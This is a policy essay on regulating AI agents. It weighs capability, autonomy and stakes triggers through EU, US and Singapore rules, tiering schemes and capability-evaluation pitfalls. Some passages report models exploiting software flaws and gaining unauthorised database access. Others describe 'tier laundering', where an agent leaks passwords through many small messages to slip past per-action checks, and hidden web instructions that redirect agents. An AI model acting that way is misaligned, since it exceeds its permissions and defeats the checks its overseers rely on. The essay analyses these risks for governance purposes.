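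All three example agents would probably be in the same tier, because each works without asking for approval at each step. That seems right for logging, since nobody watched the refund agent pay for the laptop or the research assistant choose its web pages. It makes less sense for justification. The retailer should have a good reason for letting software pay out up to 2,000 euros, but hardly anyone needs a written case for letting software summarise public web pages.

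*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Economic Forum goes further and holds that oversight in general should be proportional to an agent's autonomy. Taken literally, this would put the calculator that runs unattended all day under closer oversight than a coding agent that asks before it deletes a database. The principle works better as a rule of thumb for agents that do similar jobs. If two refund agents have the same limit, the one that pays without approval needs closer checks afterwards.

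*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the policy institute Interface, bases liability for harm caused by an agent on the agent's level of autonomy. It borrows from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives while it is driving itself, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. Interface proposes five levels for agents. Liability mostly stays with the user at the lowest two levels and begins to shift to developers and integrators (companies that build the model into a product) at levels three and four. At level five, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, developers and providers bear more of it. Interface also suggests mandatory logs of agents' decisions to show when control passed from one party to another.

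Making responsibility follow control is attractive, but an agent's user often has more control than a car's passenger. A retailer can decide whether an employee approves each refund, whereas a passenger cannot decide how well the car should drive itself. If liability fell as autonomy rose, the retailer could reduce its liability by removing the approval step. Interface partly anticipates this by proposing standards of care for users that cover how they configure an agent. The retailer would then have to justify removing the step, and an autonomy rule ought to include that kind of duty.

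Autonomy also changes more easily than anything else a rule might measure. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce an agent to support human decisions and then gradually relax its confirmation requirements. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system, but the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot project. No single change seems large enough to justify a new classification. A rule based on autonomy would need to reclassify an agent whenever its approval settings change, and the log would need to record each change and who made it.

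### Agents built on regulated models

Suppose a small software company builds the coding agent on a frontier model that it rents from a large developer. The model exceeds every compute threshold in force, and the agent has credentials for a live production system. The software company still has no duties under any of the state laws described above, because those laws bind the company that trained the model. Law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

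Adapting the model would rarely change this. The state definitions seem to require that a company itself used, or meant to use, more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, a third of the training compute would take the single chip described earlier more than a century. Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's own code or customer messages uses far less compute.

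EU law regulates an agent separately from its underlying model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the model's provider has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, while the agent's provider and deployer have duties under the chapter on high-risk systems if the agent's use is high-risk. The second set of duties therefore depends on the agent's use rather than its capability. In their survey of common agents, customer service and coding agents mostly face transparency rules and other general laws, but a customer service agent becomes high-risk if it contributes to decisions about credit or insurance.

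Large developers' own agents are an exception. California requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send summaries to the state every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar requirements. A developer that runs frontier-model agents on its own code therefore has to assess them, while a customer running much the same agent does not. The EU has partly closed the gap in supervision, although the duties still differ. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that since July 2026 the EU's AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so one office can supervise both the system and the model.

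Lawmakers could close the rest of the gap by making every agent inherit its model's class. Any agent on a model above the threshold would then need fuller logs and a written justification. This would cover the coding agent and the research assistant, but also the bookshop from earlier, which would take on new duties if it switched to a stronger model to answer the same emails. Many companies use a frontier model for simple work because it is convenient. Inherited duties would push some of them towards weaker models that make more mistakes, which seems unlikely to help their customers.

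### The case for capability triggers

The best reason to look at capability is that nobody can list everything a capable agent might do. A rule based on stakes works only if someone can identify the harmful actions, or at least the permissions that allow them. The research assistant has permission only to read public web pages, but some badly built websites let anyone change or delete a record by opening the right address. A weak model is unlikely to find such an address, but a strong one might work it out while looking for something else. Singer and colleagues note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. An agent's permissions can therefore understate what it is able to do, and the gap probably grows with capability.

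One reply is that the company should tighten the agent's permissions. For example, it could let the research assistant read only stored copies of web pages, so that no request reaches the original site. Tighter limits protect against the unexpected action, while a report from the model's developer neither stops nor records it. This reply is convincing to the extent that such limits hold. If companies can contain a strong model as reliably as a weak one, its capability adds little to what its permissions already show. But a rule that ignores capability will miss some of the most dangerous agents if strong models get around limits that hold weaker ones. The argument also supports duties on the agent's deployer, since only the deployer can log what the agent did and check its limits, and current capability laws place few duties on deployers.

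General-purpose agents pose a different problem for rules based on use. The research assistant might summarise football results in the morning and drug interactions in the afternoon, so it has no single use to classify when it goes on sale. Nannini and colleagues cite legal scholars who think systems like this already strain the AI Act's assumption that risk profiles are stable. The underlying model's capability, at least, does not change between the two tasks.

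A regulator could avoid the problem by classifying each action instead of the agent. Software can recognise a payment from the tool call, for example, regardless of what else the agent does. This works well for the refund agent and the coding agent, but less well for the research assistant, because the software that delivers its summaries can't distinguish one about football from one about drug doses. Where the harm comes from information, a capability trigger has an advantage, but only because it applies the same duties to both summaries.

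Supervising developers is also far more practical than supervising deployments. Very few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but any company with an internet connection can deploy an agent. A safety problem in one model may turn up in thousands of products, and the model's developer can fix it once for all of them. Developers also have the expertise and access to test a model properly, and duties such as testing for dangerous abilities or guarding the model against theft only make sense for them.

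But the developer of a model does not know that an online retailer has set a refund limit of 2,000 euros, or that the head of customer service approved it. The World Internet Conference argues that responsibilities should reflect each party's actual control over models, permissions and applications. On that principle, the developer should answer for the model's capabilities and the deployer for the permissions it gives the agent. Supervising a few developers is efficient, but it does not hold deployers accountable for those permissions. A regulator investigating the laptop refund could read the developer's whole safety framework without learning why the retailer let an agent make the payment.

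Defenders of capability triggers may add that capability is also a reasonable stand-in for autonomy, because capable agents tend to get less supervision. The main objection is that autonomy is a separate design decision, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues. A highly capable agent can ask its user before every action, while a much weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. In that case, a capability rule would put the heavier duties on the agent that a person is supervising.

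The objection is valid but limited, because a design decision is easy to reverse. A user who grows tired of approving requests can often switch them off, and the agent is then as autonomous as its capability allows. A rule based on capability would already cover this case, since the agent's capability did not change, while a rule based on autonomy would work only if someone detected the new setting. Capability is therefore a useful measure of how much could go wrong if supervision lapses, but a poor measure of how much supervision there is now, which is what an investigator needs to know after a particular refund or deletion.

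Capability triggers spare small firms with simple tools. The California Legislature says in SB 53 that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the European Commission makes a similar point about developers who build on existing models. This matters if the duties are expensive, because a company of ten people can run a logging system but cannot easily pay for an independent audit.

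In SB 53, legislators also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Sparing small firms does not require a capability trigger. The state laws already do it with a separate revenue test, which lawmakers could also attach to a rule based on stakes. A capability trigger adds an exemption for simple tools, whoever uses them. The online retailer would keep that exemption however large it became and however much money it let the refund agent pay out.

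## Rules that scale duties with the stakes of an action

A capability trigger puts no extra duties on the online retailer, because its refund agent runs on a small model. A stakes trigger would base duties on the agent's ability to pay out 2,000 euros without anyone checking. Stakes-based rules take two forms. Lawmakers can list high-stakes uses in advance and attach duties to every system meant for one of them, or a company can grade each action just before the agent takes it.

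The EU's AI Act is the main example of the first form. It regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities but AI systems by the risks they pose, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). An agent counts as an AI system regardless of which model it runs on.

### Listing high-stakes uses in advance

The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to those it calls high-risk. A system can fall into this class if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to check the product. It can also do so if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, the courts, and elections.

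Agents with almost identical designs can therefore have very different duties. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine types and identify the rules that apply to each. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules. An agent that monitors and restarts servers can become high-risk if the servers run critical infrastructure. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start by listing everything the agent does, every system it connects to and everyone it affects.

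None of the three example agents would normally be high-risk, because the list does not include refunds, web summaries or software maintenance for an ordinary online business. This is odd for a rule about stakes, since the coding agent could delete a company's customer records. An agent that assesses whether someone can afford a 300-euro loan, however, is on the list. The list is a proxy for stakes, much as training compute is a proxy for capability. It covers fields where lawmakers expected harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and mostly leaves out ordinary business losses.

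The provider decides, under the supervision of national authorities, whether its system is on the list. This depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use.

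Suppose a recruiter asks the research assistant to search the web for information about five job applicants and rank them. If the assistant's provider sells it for any kind of research, the assistant may count as a high-risk system, even though most customers use it to look up football results. If the provider excluded recruitment, the recruiter's firm may legally become the provider because it changed the system's purpose. According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general-purpose agents therefore face a dilemma. They can block high-risk uses by contract and technical means, or build every agent to the strictest standard that a foreseeable use would require.

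The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Under an autonomy trigger, by contrast, the recruiter could reduce its duties by approving each ranking. The Act does exempt some narrow or preparatory tasks.

### What a high-risk agent's provider and deployer must record and explain

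The agent that screens CVs shows what the duties involve. Five articles of the Act contain most of the logging, oversight and explanation duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months, monitoring the system and assigning competent people to oversee it |
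| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| 86 | Deployer | Explaining the system's role in a decision, and the main elements of the decision, to an affected person who asks |

Article 12 defines the purpose of logs more clearly than their contents. Logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. It does not mention tool calls, permissions or the person who gave the instruction, so a recruitment company has to look to technical standards for that detail. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

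Six months is a minimum that other laws can change, and it is rather short. If an applicant discovers after a year that an agent rejected nearly everyone over 50, the relevant logs may no longer exist. Storage is cheap, so the best reason for a short period is privacy, since these logs contain people's CVs.

Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The stakes therefore determine whether the Act makes oversight compulsory, and the system's autonomy helps determine how much is enough. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

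Article 86 creates the justification duty. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system with a listed use other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what part the agent played and what the decision was mainly based on. The employer would need to reconstruct the decision from the log to answer properly. The customer with the broken laptop has no such right because refunds are not a listed use. That customer might have a claim under data protection law, but only if being refused 1,400 euros counts as a significant enough effect.

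Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because of delays in writing standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the original dates.

Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent sold to private firms in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for some time. But replacing its underlying model, which companies often do, might well count as a significant change.

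The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant would therefore probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

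### Reasons owed whatever the model

American lenders had to give reasons for rejecting applicants long before AI agents existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. This adverse-action notice must state the specific, principal reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

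The duty is the same whether the model is simple or complex. A credit union that scores applicants with a ten-line formula owes the same notice as a bank with a large machine-learning system. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. The Bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents, but that does not change this duty, which comes from the statute and the rule.

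The notice needs little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how much it mattered or what length would have been enough. But even this notice is hard to produce honestly if a language model made the decision, because the lender would have to know which factors the model relied on, and the model's own account is weak evidence of that. One solution is to let an agent collect the documents and leave the decision to a formula. The credit union already has such a formula, so it can comply with little extra work. Under this rule, a lender with a simple system has less to do because the system's decisions are easy to explain, while the applicant receives the same kind of notice whichever system the lender uses.

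### Singapore's risk factors

The second form of stakes rule looks more closely at what an agent does. IMDA's framework for agentic AI, updated to version 1.5 in May 2026, defines risk as a combination of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood. It lists factors for each without giving them weights. For the three example agents, the main factors come out roughly as follows:

| Factor | Affects | Refund agent | Research assistant | Coding agent |
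|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Low, because it pays out money | High for most topics | Low, because customers rely on the system |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Orders and customers' messages | Little beyond the user's question | Possibly the whole customer database |
| Power to change things | Impact | Payments | None | Code and data |
| Reversibility | Impact | Partial, if the customer returns the money | Nothing to reverse | Depends on backups |
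| Autonomy | Likelihood | No approval at each step | No approval at each step | No approval at each step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |
| Exposure to outside content | Likelihood | Customers' messages and photographs | The public web | Any outside code it uses |

IMDA also says that harm is more likely when a company uses an outside supplier's agent, which it can see and control less, or when several agents interact. Access to external systems is on both of IMDA's lists, because an agent can do damage there and can also pick up malicious instructions. The research assistant is the most exposed of the three to such instructions, which anyone can hide in a web page, but it can do little harm by following them.

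The scheme therefore depends on more than stakes. If the retailer removed an approval step, the agent's risk would be higher under IMDA's method even if the largest possible payment stayed the same. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, goes further by tying its internal checks to five levels of agency, which combine permissions, data access and human oversight.

Neither list includes the underlying model's ability. IMDA uses "capabilities" as another term for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. Leaving out the model's ability avoids having to decide whether a stronger model makes harm more or less likely.

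### How one company sorts its IT tickets

IMDA applies these factors to a proposed use before deployment. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, built an agent that handles every internal IT request. Before switching it on, staff scored each type of request on similar factors: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers.

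About 60 percent of requests fall into the lightest tier, which includes password resets, access requests and questions about ticket status. The agent proposes a solution, and the employee who made the request confirms it or objects, without an engineer taking part. The agent records how it classified the request and how confident it was. Every two weeks a reviewer checks a sample of these records.

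Another 30 percent are in the middle tier, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems. The agent investigates and writes up the probable cause and a proposed fix, which an engineer must approve before it is applied. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

Out of 1,000 requests, engineers would approve 300 and handle 100 themselves. This is much less work than reviewing every request, and the engineers spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. The agent also gives its fullest explanations when a qualified person will read them before acting.

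Some of the boundaries between tiers look uncertain. "Access requests" are in the lightest tier and "permission modifications" in the heaviest, yet granting access usually means modifying a permission. Someone has to distinguish a request for a shared folder from a request for administrator rights. Password resets are also less reversible than they seem. If an impostor asks for one, the agent proposes it and the impostor confirms it. An engineer can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever they read in the account.

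The question about whether review is feasible is harder to justify as a measure of stakes. If an error would be serious and nobody could review the steps in time, that is a reason to keep the agent away from the task. Automating tasks because review is infeasible would put the lightest checks on some of the most dangerous actions. Dayos does not seem to make this mistake, since its agent never handles the riskiest requests, but the case study does not explain how the three scores combine.

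### A general scheme for grading actions

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes four tiers that any company could use to sort an agent's actions by stakes and reversibility. In the lightest tier, the agent acts alone and the software logs the action. In the second, the user is notified immediately and can revoke the action. The third requires approval beforehand, and the fourth forbids the action or requires several people to authorise it. The company that deploys the agent must document how it assigned the tiers, because the same action can belong in different tiers depending on the context. For example, sending an email might belong in the lightest tier in a test environment but in the third from an executive's account.

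Fatouros and colleagues use three tiers in their design for security teams at financial firms. Their scheme separates logging from justification most clearly. The software logs everything, an analyst must countersign actions in the middle tier, and only the top tier requires a named approver and a recorded justification. The three schemes would treat some typical actions as follows:

| Required oversight | Dayos's IT tickets | Bahidika's four tiers | Financial security design |
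|---|---|---|---|
| None beforehand from a specialist | Password resets | Looking up an order | Summarising an alert |
| Notice, with a chance to revoke | No such tier | Sending a standard reply | No such tier |
| Approval beforehand | Fixing a failed connection | Issuing a refund | Drafting a notice to a regulator |
| The strictest treatment | Agent barred from live releases | Clinical decisions forbidden or jointly authorised | Named approval and written reasons for actions that affect customers |

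The notification tier is useful for actions that are easy to reverse but embarrassing to get wrong. It spares people from approving each one but still gives them a chance to intervene. It works only if somebody reads the notifications, which is unlikely when hundreds arrive every day.

If every refund needed approval, the retailer with 10,000 claims a day would again need 42 full-time reviewers. It could instead review only refunds above a threshold, such as 500 euros. If three percent of claims exceeded that amount, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about ten hours a day. This fits the spirit of the scheme, since one of Bahidika's own examples is a retailer that authorises small refunds without approval.

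### The case for stakes triggers

Accountability is owed to people, who care about what happened to them. A customer wrongly refused 1,400 euros loses the same amount whether a small model or a frontier model made the mistake. If a rule excuses the retailer because its model is small, the customer gets less accountability for a reason that has nothing to do with them. The lending notice follows the better principle, since it depends on what the applicant lost.

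A stakes trigger also places duties on the deployer, which chose the agent's permissions and can explain them. Permissions are fairly easy to inspect. Hsu and colleagues grade an agent partly by twelve classes of action, from those with no side effects to those that expand the agent's own powers. They note that these classes match the permission and change-control systems that banks already run, so an examiner can check what an agent may do without testing how capable it is. On this measure alone, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data can raise the first agent's rating considerably, and the comparison leaves out data theft through security flaws.

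The classification also stays the same when the model changes, so the bookshop could upgrade its email agent without anyone having to reclassify it. A new permission requires reviewing the classification, but the company has to grant that permission deliberately, so it knows when a review is needed.

The most serious objection to basing duties only on stakes is that this ignores likelihood, and two agents with the same permissions can differ greatly in how often they go wrong. The objection is weaker for explanations after the event than for precautions. Once an agent has wrongly deleted a customer's records, the customer deserves an explanation however unlikely the mistake was. But testing and advance review aim to prevent mistakes, so it makes sense to do more of both where mistakes are more likely.

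Another worry is that small companies may struggle to meet the duties for high-stakes agents. A village pharmacy that lets an agent answer questions about doses would face duties that a hospital could meet far more easily. Lawmakers can reduce the paperwork for small companies and still treat their agents as high-stakes. The EU's 2026 amendments, for example, let smaller firms provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems but keep those systems in the same class.

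### Who does the grading

Every stakes rule needs someone to judge the stakes, often the provider, the deployer or the agent itself. At Dayos, people scored the types of request, but the agent reads each new request and decides which type it is. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main agent chooses the tier and the log records its reasons. A weak agent could apply the lightest requirements to a dangerous request, so a rule meant to apply regardless of capability still depends on it. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test the agent's choice of tier on a set of sample scenarios but have not yet done so.

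Ordinary software can grade actions more predictably if a person labels each tool in advance. That takes time when an agent has hundreds of tools, so researchers have tried using models to label them. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models each rate a tool from 1 to 5 using its name and description, and a person checks the tool if the ratings differ by two levels or more. This check would miss a tool whose misleading description led all three models to similar wrong ratings.

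A label for the whole tool can also be too crude. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades each call together with its details, because a narrow search and a bulk export can use the same tool. If the software considered only the tool, it would treat the refund agent's payments of 5 euros and 2,000 euros the same way. The stakes also depend on the environment. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) treats file deletion as irreversible in its test environment because the storage system there cannot restore files. The same command would do little harm if there were a good backup.

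Even careful people disagree about grades. Bahidika applied a version of the four tiers to 177 recorded AI incidents and measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two larger comparisons gave 0.58 and 0.77, which is respectable but leaves many disputed cases. The annotators rated harm and the system's autonomy, and Bahidika derived the tiers from those ratings, so the pilot did not test whether people agree about reversibility. The annotators also knew how each incident had turned out. The task is probably harder for a retailer, which has to grade a payment before it knows whether the claim is fraudulent.

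### Harm built from harmless steps

An agent can cause serious harm without taking any action that looks serious. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends out 25 small messages. Each action is routine, but together they could leak every password. Hsu and colleagues describe a version in which several agents can jointly carry out an action that none of them could perform alone.

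As a remedy, Bahidika proposes software that checks an agent's recent actions as well as its next one. The software keeps running totals, such as the number of changes made and sensitive files read, and compares the sequence of actions with known harmful patterns. It then applies the highest of three tiers: the tier for the next action by itself, the tier for any matching pattern, and the approval tier if a total has passed its limit. An agent that has just read the password file could need approval for even a short outgoing message.

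Nobody has evaluated this remedy yet. Its known patterns help only against tricks that someone has already thought of, and its totals cover only a single run. If a fraudster files forty claims for 50 euros each from forty accounts, the refund agent handles them in forty separate runs and each total starts again at zero. The retailer would need limits across all runs, such as a maximum per day or per delivery address.

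A harmful sequence of actions is easier to recognise afterwards. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* gives its highest severity grade to a run in which two or more completed actions become progressively more serious. A rule could base the thoroughness of a company's investigation and explanation of an incident on such a grade. The company would need records of the early steps, which seemed trivial at the time, and this is another reason to log every agent's actions.

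EU law has a similar problem with systems made of several parts. A provider could split a recruitment agent into one component that collects facts, another that compares them and a third that writes the shortlist, then argue that each performs only a minor task. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines prevent this by assessing components together when their combined output materially influences a decision. The compliance company Enzai quotes a passage that applies the same principle to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

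### One task, several categories

Grading each action separately suits a general-purpose agent, which can move between levels of stakes within a single task. To fix one bug, the coding agent might read the code, propose a change, merge it into the main version and release it to customers. Under Bahidika's scheme, these four steps range from the lightest tier to the third or fourth. A single tier for the whole agent would either make it ask permission to read a file, if based on its most dangerous step, or let it release faulty code unsupervised, if based on its usual step.

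Sorting actions into tiers does not help when the stakes depend on the purpose, as with the research assistant's summaries. An agent can rank job applicants using only actions from the lightest tier, but someone may miss out on a job because of the result. The EU's list of uses would cover this case if someone noticed that the use had changed.

Nannini and colleagues suggest a way to join the two forms. They divide an agent's work into four levels, from broadest to narrowest: domain, business process, type of decision, and single action. Each action inherits the legal duties and risks of the levels above it, and the software can then adjust oversight using live information, such as the model's confidence. A refund would inherit the fairly light duties of customer service. If the retailer later let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, those decisions would inherit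 the duties for credit, even if the agent used the same customer records and tools.

Someone still has to tell the software which process an action belongs to. The retailer can do this when it sets up the instalment plan, because it knows what the agent is for. The research assistant's provider would have to ask users their purpose or have a model infer it from their requests. Users can misstate their purpose, and the model can guess wrong.

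## How an agent's capability is misjudged without any deception

Capability-based rules go wrong when somebody misjudges what an agent can do, rather than misjudging an action or its purpose, as with stakes-based rules. This happens even when the developer, tester and regulator are all honest and no model is deliberately underperforming.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the coding agent's hacking ability puts it in the heavier tier. A tester gives it a set of hacking tasks and compares the number it solves with a threshold. That number depends on the agent's ability, but also on the tools, the time limit, the choice of tasks and the grading. A capability claim that leaves these out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI.

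### What the tester lets the agent do

Elicitation means prompting, equipping or further training a model so that a test shows its full ability. It can fail simply because the test allows only one answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), six frontier models could submit multiple answers on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, counting the best submission instead of the first raised the average score by 14.4 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, the gain was 17.3 points.

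The fairer score depends on how the agent is used. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again if it failed, so the best of many attempts is the right measure for a hacking threshold. The refund agent decides each claim once and gets no immediate feedback when it is wrong, so its success rate on a single attempt is the fairer measure.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites another benchmark on which a single model's score varied by nearly 48 points across harnesses. If a company tests a model in a basic harness and then sells it in a better one, its customers get a more capable agent than the one it tested.

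Differences this large seem unusual. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. On a larger set of easier tasks, most differences between harnesses were within five points. Similarly, in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average effect of each harness was less than one point, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of effects from changing the model was 5.2 times the range from changing the harness.

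The exceptions come from particular pairings of model and harness. In Liu and Han's tests, a harness called OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit. With another model, it led the simplest harness by 14 points. A harness that is badly connected to the benchmark can also hide most of an agent's ability. In an experiment they cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

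The model therefore usually matters more than the harness, provided the harness works. But these studies mostly compare complete sets of tools for the same job, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an agent gains a kind of tool it lacked during the test, for example if the research assistant's provider lets it run code.

A harness can affect how well a model follows rules, as well as how skilled it is. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one model followed banking conduct rules in 93.6% of cases when its harness included a reviewer, the highest rate of the four models tested. When it had to search for the policy, its rate fell to 82.1%, the lowest of the four. The margins of error overlapped between models ranked next to each other, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but a bank that tested only one harness could easily have picked the wrong model.

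### How long the agent may work

Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute measured how this limit affects a model's "time horizon" for hacking, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. Lyptus Research, a security research group, found a similar effect using a 50% success rate. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with five times as many tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

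Suppose the law put agents in the heavier tier once their hacking horizon reached two hours, and the coding agent ran on the model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to four hours. The first row below is AISI's measurement. The other two are illustrative. The second assumes a steady rise between AISI's two budgets, and the third assumes that better tools lengthen the horizon by 40%.

| Test | Time horizon | Tier |
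|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens, basic tools | About 40 minutes | Lighter |
| 10 million tokens, basic tools | About 1 hour 30 minutes | Lighter |
| 10 million tokens, better tools | About 2 hours 10 minutes | Heavier |

With 50 million tokens, the agent would pass the threshold even with basic tools. All of these results could be accurate, so a two-hour threshold means little unless the budget and tools are specified. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise argues that a threshold that doesn't specify a budget is implicitly permissive at higher levels of computation.

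Cost is a weak reason to test an agent with a small token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work with the security company Irregular in which the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,550, which a frontier developer can easily afford. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Even 50 million may be too few, because *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that every system was still improving at 100 million tokens, although the gains were shrinking.

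More computation does not help everywhere. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on SWE-Bench Pro from its usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual also added only 0.3 points. The gain on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 11.7 points, but that figure is imprecise because it is based on only 12 problems. According to AISI, extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. Tests with small budgets are therefore especially misleading about hacking, one of the abilities regulators worry about most.

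### Changes after the test

A correct classification can become outdated without any visible change to the product. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version solved a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a regulator who had classified "Claude Mythos Preview" based on the first result could not have told from the name that the classification was outdated.

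Suppliers also replace the models that agents run on. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, V4.1-Flash, on 45 hard coding tasks. In the OpenCode harness, the old model solved 19 and the new one solved 27. In the simplest harness, the old model solved 22, while the new one solved 21 in its first run and 20 in its second. Some of this may be chance, since the old model ran only once in each of these harnesses, but an upgrade evidently does not improve every agent equally. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. If the refund agent's supplier upgraded its model, the agent might get better at reading photographs and worse at applying the returns policy. The retailer could at least tell when the change happened from the model version in each log entry.

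Harnesses change even more often. A study that Liu and Han cite found that popular ones have more than two releases a day, so retesting after every release is impractical. It is probably also unnecessary, because in the same study 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement with the model held fixed.

### One score for many abilities

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Under a rule with a threshold of 165 on the overall index, a coding agent would have heavier duties when running on Astra than on Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering.

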